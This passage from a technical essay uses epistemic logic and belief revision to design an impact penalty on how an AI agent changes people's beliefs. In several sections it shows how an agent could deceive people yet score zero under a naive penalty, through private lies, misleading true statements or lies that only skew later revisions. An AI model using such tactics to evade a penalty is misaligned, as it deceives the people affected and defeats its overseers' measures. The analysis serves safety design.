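| B_Ben B_Ana ¬p | No | No | No | No |

A more elaborate deception would make the last two formulas true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "misleading private announcement", in which the agent secretly tells Ana that p is true while Ben thinks the agent is secretly telling her that p is false. Ben then believes ¬p and believes that Ana does too. Ana believes p and knows that the agent has fooled Ben.

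The agent's statement would have affected Ben in the same way if the agent had believed it. Van Ditmarsch also models the speaker, and calls an announcement of φ truthful if the speaker believes φ, lying if the speaker believes ¬φ, and bluffing if the speaker believes neither. A credulous listener treats all three as truthful. A penalty on the listener's false beliefs would therefore apply to honest mistakes as well as lies.

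To apply the penalty to its own possible mistakes, an agent that is unsure about p needs a model of its action that works whether or not p is true. The action models above don't work if p is false, because the actual event has the precondition p and the update is then undefined. Klein and Rendsvig (2017), in *Convergence, Continuity and Recurrence in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, solve this by allowing several candidates for the actual event. Exactly one candidate's precondition must hold in each case. Telling Ben that p is false would then be event l if p is true and event t if p is false.

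### Beliefs that become false without changing

The private message makes one of Ben's beliefs false. Ben correctly believed at the start that Ana did not believe p (B_Ben ¬B_Ana p), and he still believes this after the message, when she does believe p. The message looks harmless in the table because it makes only one of the eight formulas true, B_Ana p, and Ana's belief is correct.

None of Ben's other beliefs has changed either, at any modal depth. This follows from a general rule for action models: if an event e occurs, a person believes ψ afterwards exactly when they believed beforehand that ψ would be true after each event they consider possible. The only event Ben considers possible is n, which changes nothing, so he believes ψ after the message exactly when he believed it before.

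A measure that only records changes in people's beliefs would thus give Ben a score of zero. It would record Ana's new belief, but the exemption would remove that change from the penalty if the agent's task was to inform her. The agent could then deceive Ben about Ana without penalty. To prevent this, the designer has to compare what people believe with what is true, including what is true about other people's beliefs. For example, the formula B_Ana p ∧ B_Ben ¬B_Ana p (Ana believes p, but Ben believes she doesn't) is false in the starting model and true after the message.

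The eight formulas cannot distinguish this secret from an openly confidential conversation. Suppose Ben sees the agent tell Ana whether p is true, but cannot hear the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "semi-private announcement". Its action model has two events, with preconditions p and ¬p, which Ana can tell apart and Ben cannot. Afterwards Ana believes p and the other seven formulas are false, just as they are after the secret message. But in this case Ben has no false beliefs. He no longer believes that Ana does not believe p, because he knows she has learned whether p is true.

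These two actions differ in what Ben thinks may be happening, which the designer has to guess when drawing the arrows between events. If Ben suspects that Ana is receiving a message, and so considers both m and n possible, he does not end up with the false belief. The agent's penalty therefore depends on an assumption about how attentive or suspicious Ben is.

Physical actions can do the same. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) describes an action in which one agent learns that p was true but is now false, while another notices nothing. Suppose p means "the keys are in the drawer" and is common knowledge between Ana and Ben, so the model has a single world u. A robot takes the keys out while Ana watches and Ben is away. The event r, "the robot takes the keys", has p as its precondition and makes p false. Ana knows that r is occurring, and Ben thinks that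 n is.

After the update, the actual world is (u, r), where p is false, and Ben's only arrow from it leads to (u, n), where p is true. Ben still believes that the keys are in the drawer and that Ana believes so too, but both beliefs are now false.

Sometimes the person who acts cannot tell which event has occurred. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier et al., 2020) models a general who sends another general a message that he will attack at dawn, knowing that the enemy may capture the messenger. There are two possible events: either the messenger changes camps and the second general learns the plan, or the messenger ends up in neither camp. The sender cannot distinguish them, so even if the message arrives, he does not know that the second general has learned the plan. Each successful confirmation adds a level of knowledge and a world to the model, but the plan never becomes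 common knowledge. An AI system that sends an email is in the same position, so it has to allow for both outcomes when it estimates the penalty.

### Listeners who already believe the opposite

The lie to Ben worked because he was undecided. Suppose instead that someone has already announced p, so that the model contains only w and Ben believes p. If the agent now tells him the same lie, the new worlds are (w, l) and (w, n). Ben thinks the truthful message t is occurring, but t requires ¬p, which is true nowhere in the model. He has no arrows from the actual world, so he considers no world possible.

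With no arrows, Ben believes every formula, because belief requires only that a formula be true at every world his arrows lead to. He believes both p and ¬p, and both that Ana believes p and that she does not. The belief state no longer meets the KD45 condition that every world must have at least one arrow.

Honest corrections cause the same problem. If Ben wrongly believes ¬p and the agent truthfully announces p, the announcement deletes the only world he considered possible. The logic then represents him as believing everything, including every falsehood. A penalty on false beliefs would be highest just after the agent corrected his mistake, so the agent would learn not to correct people's mistakes.

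The formalism also fails when people are mistaken only about one another's beliefs. After the secret message to Ana, she is undecided about p in both of the worlds Ben considers possible. If the agent then tries to undo the deception by announcing that Ana believes p, the announcement deletes both worlds and again leaves Ben believing everything.

Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2024), in *Consistent Update Synthesis via Privatized Beliefs*, give a similar example with three brothers preparing for an exam. All of them know that none of them knows the answer to a question. Loki falsely tells Balder that he overheard Thor boasting of knowing that the answer is p. Balder should come to believe that Thor and Loki both believe p, without believing p himself. In the standard logic, a private message with this content makes Balder's beliefs inconsistent, and a public announcement of what Balder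 is to believe does the same to all three brothers. Their method avoids this by giving each person's beliefs, and their beliefs about each other person, a separate part of the model. The update then changes only the parts that the message concerns. So far the method covers only messages that add beliefs, not those that make someone doubt an earlier belief.

A speaker may be unable to predict whether a listener's beliefs will become inconsistent. Van Ditmarsch shows this with a riddle in which Anne and Bill each receive a whole number and know that the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne lies by saying, "I know your number." Bill thinks that she has 2 or 4, and she could not know his number in either case, so he is left with no accessible world. If he had 1, he would have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0. Anne cannot tell whether he has 1 or 3, so she does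 not know which will happen.

Van Ditmarsch considers three kinds of listener. The first accepts every statement, even if their beliefs become inconsistent, as in the models above. The second is sceptical and ignores any statement that contradicts what they already believe. To model this, the designer adds an event for listeners who believe the opposite, which leaves their arrows unchanged. Their beliefs remain consistent, but no statement can correct their mistakes. An agent that assumed everyone was sceptical would predict that telling a mistaken person the truth had no effect, so a penalty would give it no reason to try.

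The third kind of listener gives up the old belief and accepts the new one without contradiction. Arrows between worlds are not enough to model this, because they do not determine what Ben would consider possible if all the worlds he now considers possible were ruled out. The designer also needs to rank the other worlds by plausibility. AGM revision sets out the conditions a rational change of belief should meet.

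## Modelling how listeners correct mistaken beliefs with AGM revision

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the AGM theory in 1985. It concerns one person who accepts one new sentence, which may contradict what they already believe. *Belief Revision I* (Huber, 2014) describes it as a theory of how an ideal reasoner should change their mind, so how closely real people follow it is a question for psychologists.

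The theory represents a person's beliefs as a *belief set* K, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi therefore read K as the set of sentences a person is committed to believing.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

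A belief set can change in three ways:

- *Expansion*, K + φ, adds φ and whatever follows from it together with K. It removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ φ, removes φ, along with enough other beliefs that φ no longer follows from the rest.
- *Revision*, K ∗ φ, adds φ and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

If φ contradicts K, expansion produces a set that contains every sentence. This is what happened to Ben when a public announcement contradicted his beliefs. Revision avoids it by making room for φ first, as a rule known as the Levi identity states:

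K ∗ φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ

Contraction is the difficult step. Someone who believes p and believes that p implies q can't stop believing q without giving up one of the other two beliefs, and logic does not determine which. The AGM postulates therefore only set conditions that any rational revision should meet.

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The new beliefs include all their own consequences | K ∗ φ is a belief set |
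| Success | The listener accepts φ | φ ∈ K ∗ φ |
| Inclusion | The listener adds nothing except φ and what follows from it and the old beliefs | K ∗ φ ⊆ K + φ |
| Vacuity | If φ is compatible with the old beliefs, the listener keeps them all and adds φ | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K ∗ φ = K + φ |
| Consistency | The new beliefs are consistent unless φ contradicts itself | If φ is consistent, so is K ∗ φ |
| Extensionality | Only the content of φ matters, not its wording | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then K ∗ φ = K ∗ ψ |
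| Superexpansion | Learning φ and ψ together adds nothing that learning φ and then adding ψ would not | K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K ∗ φ) + ψ |
| Subexpansion | The reverse also holds, if ψ is compatible with the beliefs after learning φ | If ¬ψ ∉ K ∗ φ, then (K ∗ φ) + ψ ⊆ K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) |

Success is the most disputed of the basic postulates, because people reject some statements as too implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories that drop it. In *screened revision*, for example, the listener has core beliefs that no statement can dislodge, and accepts only what is compatible with them. A designer could use screened revision to model someone who accepts correction on most subjects but not all.

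AGM also has postulates for contraction, which matter if an agent withdraws something it has said. The most debated is Recovery, which requires that a person who gives up φ and then adds it again regain all their old beliefs. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had children. If a reliable source now reports that Cleopatra had a child, Recovery implies that the reader will again believe she had both a son and a daughter. A penalty calculated from this prediction would count two beliefs that a sensible reader would not hold.

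### Plausibility orders

The postulates are easier to apply in terms of possible worlds. A plausibility order ranks all the worlds, with ties allowed, and w ≤ v means w is at least as plausible as v. The person believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. After learning φ, they believe whatever is true in all the most plausible of the worlds where φ is true.

Adam Grove proved in 1988, as Huber explains, that every plausibility order gives a revision that meets all eight postulates, and that every revision that meets them comes from such an order. Grove pictured the order as a system of nested spheres. The innermost sphere contains the worlds that fit the person's present beliefs, and each larger one adds less plausible worlds. To revise by φ, the person moves outwards to the first sphere that contains a world where φ is true. The φ-worlds in that sphere are then the worlds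 that fit the person's new beliefs.

The order also determines *conditional beliefs*, such as what Ben would believe about q if he learned that p was false. Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, note that conditional belief cannot be defined in terms of plain belief. A pointed Kripke model therefore does not contain enough information to predict how a listener would correct a mistaken belief, so the designer has to add a plausibility order for each listener.

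### Minimal change is not an impact penalty

AGM revision and impact penalties both favour small changes, but AGM revision does not itself supply an impact penalty. It minimises the change needed to accept a given φ, and the speaker chooses φ. For example, *Distance semantics for belief revision* (2001) starts from any measure of distance between possible worlds and has the listener adopt the φ-worlds closest to those that fit their old beliefs. If φ is a devastating lie, even the smallest change that lets the listener accept it may be very large.

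*How Hard to Tell?* (2021) studies a speaker who looks for one announcement that will make each listener believe something the speaker has chosen for that listener. Each listener has a belief set and revises it according to AGM. In one example, a prosecutor believes that if the evidence is sound, the accused is guilty, while the accused believes that if it is sound, he is not guilty. The judge announces that the evidence is sound. Neither has to give up any belief, so both satisfy the AGM postulates by expansion, adding the announcement to their beliefs and drawing the consequences. The prosecutor concludes that the accused is guilty and the accused concludes that he is not, so one of them must now have a false belief.

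The same method works with larger audiences. Even with only two basic facts, one announcement can lead three listeners to beliefs that cannot all be true. An earlier paper on the problem, *Belief manipulation through propositional announcements*, allows the speaker to lie and describes a tool that controls robots by choosing what to tell them. A planner that can predict AGM revisions can use those predictions to mislead people as easily as to avoid misleading them. The theory therefore belongs in the agent's world model, and the penalty must be defined separately.

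### The same beliefs, different revisions

Suppose Ben believes both p and q, then learns that p is false. He has to choose between two worlds, (¬p, q) and (¬p, ¬q).

Mukesh Dalal introduced a well-known operator in 1988 that ranks worlds by *Hamming distance*, the number of basic facts on which two worlds differ. The closer a world is to the nearest world that fits the person's beliefs, the more plausible it is. Ben's beliefs fit only (p, q). The world (¬p, q) is at distance 1 from it and (¬p, ¬q) is at distance 2, so Ben keeps his belief in q.

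The postulates also allow the opposite ranking. If Ben finds (¬p, ¬q) more plausible than (¬p, q), he gives up q and believes ¬q. A simple measure of impact would count how many of four formulas change their truth value:

| Formula | Before | After, with Dalal's order | After, with the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| B_Ben p | Yes | No | No |
| B_Ben ¬p | No | Yes | Yes |
| B_Ben q | Yes | Yes | No |
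| B_Ben ¬q | No | No | Yes |
| Number of changes | | 2 | 4 |

If Ben finds the two worlds equally plausible, he gives up q without believing ¬q, and the number of changes is 3. In all three cases the agent says the same thing and Ben starts with the same beliefs, yet the penalty can double. Even an agent that knew everything Ben believes about p and q could not calculate the penalty.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why two people might differ in this way. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it (q). Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob believes p and also that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob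 expects her not to.

Van Benthem and Smets remark that ranking all the worlds in one order captures the idea that someone who believes p and q will keep q after learning ¬p. Bob is a counterexample, since he ranks all the worlds in one order but gives up q.

Dalal's operator predicts Abe's response for both men if p and q are the basic facts. But the designer could instead describe the situation with p and a fact r, "Ms Smith votes as her party does". Both men believe p and r. The nearest world where p is false is then the one where r is still true, so the operator predicts Bob's response for both. As with the spinning fan, the result depends on how the designer represents the world.

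*Minimal Change in Modal Logic S5* (Aguilera-Ventura, Ben-Naim and Herzig, 2025) addresses a related criticism of AGM, that it treats someone who believes "p and q" exactly like someone who believes "p, and if p then q". The two are logically equivalent when "if p then q" means only that p is not true without q. The paper shows that the problem disappears if "if p then q" means that q is true in every possible world where p is. This would help a designer who knew which of a person's beliefs were rules of this kind, but the designer also can't learn that from the person's beliefs about p and q.

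### True statements that create false beliefs

A revision can also go wrong when the speaker tells the truth. Suppose a building has a north door and a south door, where p means that the north door is open and q that the south door is. Ben is sure that they are not both closed. He ranks the remaining worlds as follows, from most to least plausible:

1. (¬p, q): only the south door is open
2. (p, ¬q): only the north door is open
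3. (p, q): both are open (actual)

Ben believes ¬p, which is false, and q, which is true. The agent truthfully tells him that the north door is open. The second world is the most plausible one in which p is true, so Ben now believes p and ¬q. He has corrected his mistake about the north door but replaced a true belief about the south door with a false one. All four formulas in the earlier table have changed.

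Van Benthem and Smets give a similar example under the heading "Misleading with the truth", in which the listener correctly believes something for a wrong reason and a true statement removes the reason. They call a belief *safe* if it is true at every world at least as plausible as the actual one, since no true statement about the facts can make the listener give it up. Ben's belief in q is not safe, because q is false at the second world, which he finds more plausible than the actual one.

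Whether a penalty applies here depends on how it treats corrections. Ben has one false belief about the doors both before and after the statement, so a penalty on the change in the total number of false beliefs would be zero. A penalty on new false beliefs, with no credit for corrections, would apply, but the agent would not have to stay silent, because it could say that both doors are open. Ben would then correctly believe p and q, and only two formulas would change instead of four, so the more informative statement has the smaller impact on either measure.

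### When the world itself has changed

AGM revision is meant for cases in which a person learns more about a world that has stayed the same. If the world has changed, the person needs what Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon called *update*. (The product update of dynamic epistemic logic is a different and more general operation, in spite of the name.)

Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, illustrates the difference with two rooms, A and B. Each has a motion-activated light that stays on until someone switches it off by hand. A woman outside believes that the lights are either both on or both off. In the first version, nobody has entered either room, and she sees a photograph of room B with the light on. She can conclude that both lights are on. In the second version, she sees a robot enter room B. She can conclude that the light in B is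 now on, but not that the light in A is, since both may have been off before the robot entered.

Revision selects the new worlds closest to the woman's beliefs as a whole. The news that B is on is compatible with those beliefs, so by the Vacuity postulate she keeps them all, including the belief that the lights match. Update instead determines separately what each world she considered possible would have become. The world with both lights on stays as it is, and the world with both lights off becomes one in which only B is on, so she considers both results possible.

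If the robot is the agent being penalised, the wrong choice gives it the wrong penalty. Suppose both lights were off. A designer who used revision would predict that the woman now believed the light in A was on, and the robot would lose reward for a false belief she does not have. Action models with postconditions give the right answer here, because they also change each world separately.

Revision and update are formally close. Bonanno shows that six of the eight AGM postulates also hold for the version of update that ranks all worlds, and that the other two, Vacuity and Subexpansion, have weaker counterparts. Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part II*, derive both operations from a single process. A person starts with a ranking of how things may develop and rules out whatever does not fit the evidence. In their account, revision is the case in which the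 person is fully convinced that the facts do not change. A listener who is unsure whether the agent is reporting an old fact or one it has just brought about needs a mixture of revision and update.

### Revising more than once

An agent in a conversation makes many statements, but AGM covers only how a listener revises her beliefs after the first. Huber gives the example of Sophia, who expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and who thinks that weather forecasts are never wrong. When she hears a forecast of rain for both days, she gives up her belief about Wednesday, which she holds least firmly. Then Tuesday turns out to be sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are not always reliable, but AGM does not determine which she should believe, because the first revision used her original plausibility order to produce a new belief set without producing a new order.

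Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four conditions on the new order in 1997. When the listener learns φ:

- any two worlds where φ is true keep their relative order
- so do any two worlds where φ is false
- if a world where φ is true was more plausible than one where φ is false, it still is
- if it was at least as plausible, it still is

If a listener who meets these conditions hears a statement and then accepts another that contradicts it, they end up with the same beliefs as if they had heard only the second. An agent that lied to such a listener and then told them a truth incompatible with the lie would therefore leave them with no false beliefs from the lie.

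The conditions allow different policies. In *radical* revision, all the worlds where φ is true become more plausible than all the worlds where it is false. In *conservative* revision, only the most plausible worlds where φ is true become the most plausible overall. A public announcement of φ is more drastic than either, because it deletes the worlds where φ is false, and the listener can never consider them possible again.

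The choice of policy can determine whether a true statement made later misleads someone. Suppose the agent reminds Ben that the south door is open (q), which he already believes, before telling him about the north door.

| How Ben takes the reminder | His order afterwards | His beliefs after then learning p |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | (¬p, q), (p, q) | p and q |
| Radical revision | (¬p, q), (p, q), (p, ¬q) | p and q |
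| Conservative revision | (¬p, q), (p, ¬q), (p, q) | p and ¬q |

The reminder changes none of Ben's current beliefs about the doors, so a penalty based on those beliefs would not count it. But the reminder prevents the later mistake under the first two policies.

An agent could do harm in the same way. Suppose Ben's order is instead (¬p, q), (p, q), (p, ¬q), so that he would respond correctly to the news about the north door. The agent falsely tells him that exactly one door is open. Ben already believes this, so his beliefs don't change. But if he revises radically, (p, ¬q) becomes more plausible to him than (p, q), and if someone else then truthfully tells him that the north door is open, he will conclude that the south door is closed. A penalty on changes of belief, or on new false beliefs, would be zero when the agent told the lie. To penalise the lie, the designer would have to make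 the penalty compare conditional beliefs as well.

Mistakes of this kind do not always disappear as people learn more. Baltag and Smets give examples in which someone who learns only true information keeps changing their mind forever. However, Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets proved in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* that someone who uses either radical revision or the policy of deleting worlds can learn everything that is learnable in principle. This requires a suitable initial plausibility order, and observations that include all the true data and nothing false. An agent that selects which truths to mention does not meet the second requirement.

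### Plausibility action models

AGM describes what happens when a person accepts a sentence, but it doesn't cover private messages or people who misread an event. Action models cover both, but they fail when a listener has a mistaken belief. Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets combined the two by giving each person a plausibility order over the events as well as over the worlds.

The new worlds are again pairs of an old world and an event whose precondition was true there. Among the pairs a person cannot rule out, (w, e) is at least as plausible as (v, f) if

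- event e is more plausible than event f, or
- the events are equally plausible, and w was at least as plausible as v.

In short, the latest evidence comes first, and the old order breaks ties.

This solves the problem of correcting Ben. Suppose he wrongly believes ¬p, so he finds v, where p is false, more plausible than w, where p is true. The agent tells him p. He considers two events possible, one in which the agent is right, with precondition p, and one in which the agent is wrong, with precondition ¬p. If he finds the first event more plausible, the pair containing w becomes the most plausible and he believes p. He still considers ¬p possible, so he can change his mind again. If he finds the two events equally plausible, the pairs keep the old order of their worlds and he goes on believing ¬p. The order over events therefore represents how far he trusts the agent, and a designer can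 model credulous and sceptical listeners with the same rule.

Belief revision also allows the agent to undo the secret message to Ana. In the earlier model, Ben was certain that nothing had happened, so the later announcement that Ana believed p left him with no possible worlds. Suppose instead that he finds it most plausible that nothing happened, but doesn't rule out that the agent told Ana p. The world in which she received the message then stays in his plausibility order, ranked below the others. When the agent announces that Ana believes p, only this world remains, so Ben correctly concludes that she believes p and that p is true.

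The designer has to specify these less plausible events in advance, in some detail. Van Benthem and Smets describe a coin whose upper face neither Alice nor Bob can see, though both believe it shows heads. Bob secretly looks. Alice considers it most plausible that nothing happened, but the designer must also specify whether she would expect him to have seen heads or tails if she found out that he had looked. In their version, she would expect heads.

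In *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, Bolander and Grosinger use plausibility models to decide which mistaken beliefs a robot should correct. For example, Hanna believes that a dispenser contains sugar when it contains salt, and that the car parked behind her house is red when it is blue. If she is about to add the dispenser's contents to her coffee, the robot should tell her about the salt. The colour of the car may never matter, and correcting her about everything could be meddlesome.

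Their model separates what Hanna expects of a future situation from what she will believe once she is in it. Before she sips the coffee, she expects it to be sweet. Once she has tasted it, she knows about the salt. A penalty based only on her final beliefs would miss her earlier mistake about the dispenser, even though that mistake had already spoilt the coffee. To count the mistake, the penalty would have to be based on her beliefs at the time she acts on them.

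### Several people at once

AGM also leaves out beliefs about beliefs. Van Benthem and Smets point out that if it included them, the Success postulate would fail for sentences that become false when someone learns them, such as the Moore sentence about Ana. Guillaume Aucher extended the theory to several people in 2010. Caridroit, Konieczny and colleagues explain in *On Distances Between KD45n Kripke Models and Their Use for Belief Revision* (2016) that Aucher's models describe the situation as one of the people involved sees it, whereas a pointed Kripke model describes it as an outside observer would.

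*Private Revision in a Multi-Agent Setting* (Caridroit, Konieczny and colleagues, 2015) takes an outside observer's view of one person privately learning a plain fact, which may contradict that person's beliefs. Its postulates adapt those of AGM and add three conditions: the facts stay the same, nobody else's beliefs change, and the person's beliefs about what others believe do not change. Any ordinary AGM operator, such as Dalal's, can determine what the person now believes about the facts. The resulting beliefs are at least as specific as those Aucher's method produces, and sometimes more specific, because Aucher's method does not let the person pick out the most plausible of the worlds that fit the news.

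In their example, the first person believes that x and y are both false, and the second believes that both are true. The second also believes that the first thinks x and y have the same truth value. When the first person privately learns that both are true, this last belief happens to remain correct. But if Ben wrongly believes ¬p, Ana knows this, and the agent corrects him in private, the conditions guarantee that Ana still believes that Ben believes ¬p. The correction removes Ben's false belief but makes Ana's belief about him false. The agent could have avoided this by correcting Ben in front of her.

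*A Model-Theoretic Approach to Belief Revision in Multi-Agent Belief Logic* (Liang and Liu, 2023) models how a third person revises their beliefs about the facts and about what everyone else believes. An AI agent that tracks its listeners' beliefs is in this third person's position. In the paper's example, *a* has an apple, *a* and *b* both believe this, and each believes that the other believes it. The third person then learns that *a* no longer has an apple and believes this, and that *b* has one and believes this. After a plausible revision, the third person still thinks that *b* believes *a* has an apple, and that *a* and *b* each believe the other believes it.

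This follows from the principle of minimal change, since the news didn't include anything about what b believes about a's apple. The result would be wrong if a had eaten the apple in front of b. An action model would represent who was watching, but here the third person has to work this out and include it in the news. The example also involves a change in the world, so by Katsuno and Mendelzon's distinction it would call for update rather than revision.

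Liang and Liu revise beliefs by selecting the situations that fit the new information and are closest to those that fit the old beliefs. A formula about beliefs can have infinitely many Kripke models, so they describe each situation only up to a fixed modal depth, which leaves finitely many to compare. They prove that the resulting operator satisfies all the AGM postulates. The operator relies on a distance between situations that differ in what people believe about one another, and an impact penalty also needs such a distance.

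## Measuring how far apart two belief states are

Different diagrams can represent the same beliefs, so a distance between belief states cannot just count the differences between diagrams. Suppose a designer models a public announcement of p with two events. The agent speaks at noon in one and a minute later in the other, and nobody notices the time. Product update then gives two worlds instead of one. p is true in both, and Ana and Ben each have arrows from both worlds to both worlds. They believe exactly what they would in the one-world model, so the distance between the two models should be zero.

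### Bisimulation and the conditions on a distance

Two pointed Kripke models are *bisimilar* if there is a way to match their worlds so that:

- the two actual worlds match
- matching worlds agree on every fact
- if a person has an arrow from a world x to a world y in either model, and x matches x′ in the other, then the person also has an arrow from x′ to some world that matches y

Two finite models are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas about facts and beliefs. In the example, both the noon world and the later world match the single world of the simpler model.

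Caridroit and colleagues require a distance d between models M, N and O to meet four conditions:

- d(M, N) = 0 exactly when M and N are bisimilar
- d(M, N) = d(N, M), which is *symmetry*
- d(M, O) ≤ d(M, N) + d(N, O), which is the *triangle inequality*
- d(M, N) is never negative

To meet the first condition, they reduce each model to its smallest bisimilar version before comparing it with another, which adds to the computation.

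The triangle inequality ensures that an agent penalized for each step separately can't lower its total penalty by taking a detour. It also limits the effect of errors in the world model. If the predicted outcome and the predicted baseline are each within e of the true ones, the penalty is wrong by at most 2e.

A weaker kind of matching follows the arrows for only n steps from the actual world. Two models that match in this way are *n-bisimilar*. If there are finitely many facts and people, this means that the same formulas of modal depth n or less are true in both models. For example, the secret message to Ana and the openly confidential conversation produce 1-bisimilar models, since Ana believes p and Ben is undecided in both. The models are not 2-bisimilar, because after the secret message, but not after the conversation, Ben believes that Ana does not believe p. Caridroit and colleagues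 proved that if two models have at most m worlds each and are m-bisimilar, they are fully bisimilar.

This suggests a simple distance, 1/2ⁿ, where n is the smallest depth at which the models differ. Klein and Rendsvig show that it meets the conditions, but it is too crude for a penalty. The public announcement, the private message to Ana and the private lie to Ben all change a belief of depth one, so all three are at distance 1/2 from silence.

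### Weighted lists of formulas

Klein and Rendsvig (2017), in *Metrics for Formal Structures, with an Application to Kripke Models and their Dynamics*, describe a more flexible construction. The designer chooses a list of formulas, which they call a *descriptor*, and gives each formula φ a weight w(φ) greater than zero. The distance between two belief states is the sum of the weights of the formulas on which they differ:

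d(M, N) = Σ w(φ), over every φ in the descriptor that is true in one model and false in the other

If the list is finite and every weight is 1, this is the Hamming distance. Klein and Rendsvig also allow infinite lists, but then the weights must have a finite sum to keep distances finite. For example, publicly announcing p makes it common knowledge, so at every depth two more formulas become true in which Ana's and Ben's beliefs alternate, such as B_Ana B_Ben B_Ana p and B_Ben B_Ana B_Ben p at depth three. With equal weights, the distance between the state after the announcement and the state after silence would be infinite. If the weight starts at 1 and halves at each further depth, the distance is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + …, or 4.

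Logically equivalent formulas count only once. The distance always satisfies symmetry and the triangle inequality, but two belief states are at distance zero whenever they agree on every formula in the list, even if they differ on others. Klein and Rendsvig call such a list, or descriptor, *representative* if the truth values of its formulas settle the truth value of every other formula. For finite models, only a representative descriptor guarantees that states at distance zero are bisimilar.

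The eight formulas used to compare the four actions on Ana and Ben make a short descriptor. Suppose the four formulas of depth one have weight 1 and the four nested ones have weight 1/2. (Discounting nested beliefs can mislead when people act on what they think others believe.) The distances are:

| | Silence | Public announcement | Private message to Ana | Private lie to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
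| Silence | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Public announcement | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Private message to Ana | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Private lie to Ben | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

When the baseline is silence, the most open action has the greatest impact, and a lie has the same impact as the truth. If the agent's task is to inform Ana, B_Ana p is exempt from the penalty, so the announcement scores 2 and the private message scores 0.

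The choice of formulas also determines how a change of mind compares with learning something new. On this list, Ben's beliefs move by 1 if he goes from undecided to believing ¬p, and by 2 if he goes from believing p to believing ¬p. Klein and Rendsvig give an example descriptor that also contains a formula for being undecided. Any move between belief, disbelief and indecision then changes the truth values of exactly two formulas, so with equal weights these moves all count the same.

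### A surcharge for false beliefs

To score the lie differently from the truth, the designer can add an extra penalty c for each false belief about the facts that a person holds in the outcome but not in the baseline. The private message still scores 1, but the lie scores 1 + c. If c is 3, the lie scores 4, which is more than the announcement scores.

The measure is no longer symmetric. The penalty is 1 + c for moving Ben from indecision to a false belief, but 1 for moving him back. A designer could restore symmetry by adding the formula "p is true and Ben believes ¬p" to the descriptor with weight c, but correcting a false belief would then carry the same extra penalty as causing one. If Ben believed ¬p in the baseline, the penalty for telling him the truth would be at least 2 + c, more than the penalty for the original lie.

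The one-way surcharge is therefore better for a penalty. Relative reachability, which counts only losses, isn't symmetric either, and *Distance semantics for belief revision* finds no obvious reason why the distances used in revision should be symmetric. The triangle inequality still holds, because any false belief that is new after two steps must have been introduced in one of them. The designer only has to track which state is the baseline. A correction still changes at least two formulas, so c must be greater than 1 if lying to an undecided person is to be penalized more than correcting a mistaken one.

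The surcharge can also cover false beliefs about other people's beliefs. The private message causes one, since Ben still thinks Ana does not believe p. The lie also causes one, since Ana doesn't realise that Ben now believes ¬p. Suppose each such belief adds s to the penalty. If the agent has to inform Ana and B_Ana p is exempt, the private message has a penalty of s and the public announcement has a penalty of 2. The agent will make the public announcement if s is greater than 2 and send the private message if s is less than 2.

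### How errors carry over from one action to the next

An agent has to predict the outcome of its action from an imperfect model of what people believe now. Klein and Rendsvig proved that product update is *uniformly continuous* for any representative descriptor, so for any margin of error, a sufficiently accurate model of the starting belief state keeps the prediction within that margin. The theorem requires that the action model has finitely many different preconditions and that exactly one candidate for the actual event can occur in each belief state.

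It holds for every choice of weights on such a descriptor, so it does not help the designer choose between them. It also doesn't extend to short lists like the eight formulas. Suppose the agent has told Ana that p is true, and Ben saw them talking. In one version, Ben knows that the agent told her whether p is true. In the other, he thinks the agent either told her that p is true or didn't mention p. The eight formulas have the same truth values in both versions, so the distance between the versions is 0. Someone then announces, "Ana does not believe that p is false." In the first version, Ben concludes that p is true, since otherwise Ana would believe that p is false. In the second, he learns nothing, because he never thought she might believe that. The distance is now 2.

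Even with a representative descriptor, the theorem does not establish how accurate the starting model must be. The rules for rewriting formulas about the state after an announcement suggest that, to predict beliefs of depth n after an announcement of depth k, an agent may need to know what people believed beforehand up to depth n + k. After ten announcements about what somebody believes, each of depth one, predicting beliefs of depth one may require accuracy to depth eleven. If weights halve with each level, a formula of that depth has a weight of 1/1,024, so an initial error of about a thousandth can become an error of 1. Announcements of plain facts have depth zero, so they do not magnify errors in this way.

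For any fixed number of actions, some starting accuracy is still enough, but no starting accuracy is guaranteed to be enough for an unlimited number. Klein and Rendsvig studied what happens when the same action is repeated forever. If the action's preconditions concern only facts and the action changes no facts, the belief state converges to one that the action leaves unchanged. Without either of these restrictions, repeated updates can imitate any computer program. They use this to build a counter that keeps adding one to a number stored in a Kripke model. The belief state never settles into a cycle, but it returns arbitrarily close to its earlier states infinitely often. They also proved that no procedure can determine in every case whether such a sequence eventually repeats.

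These results cover the action models of ordinary dynamic epistemic logic. Klein and Rendsvig conjecture that continuity also holds for plausibility action models, which a designer needs to model listeners who correct their mistakes.

### Six distances that disagree

Other distances compare the worlds directly, without a list of formulas. Caridroit and colleagues examined six of them:

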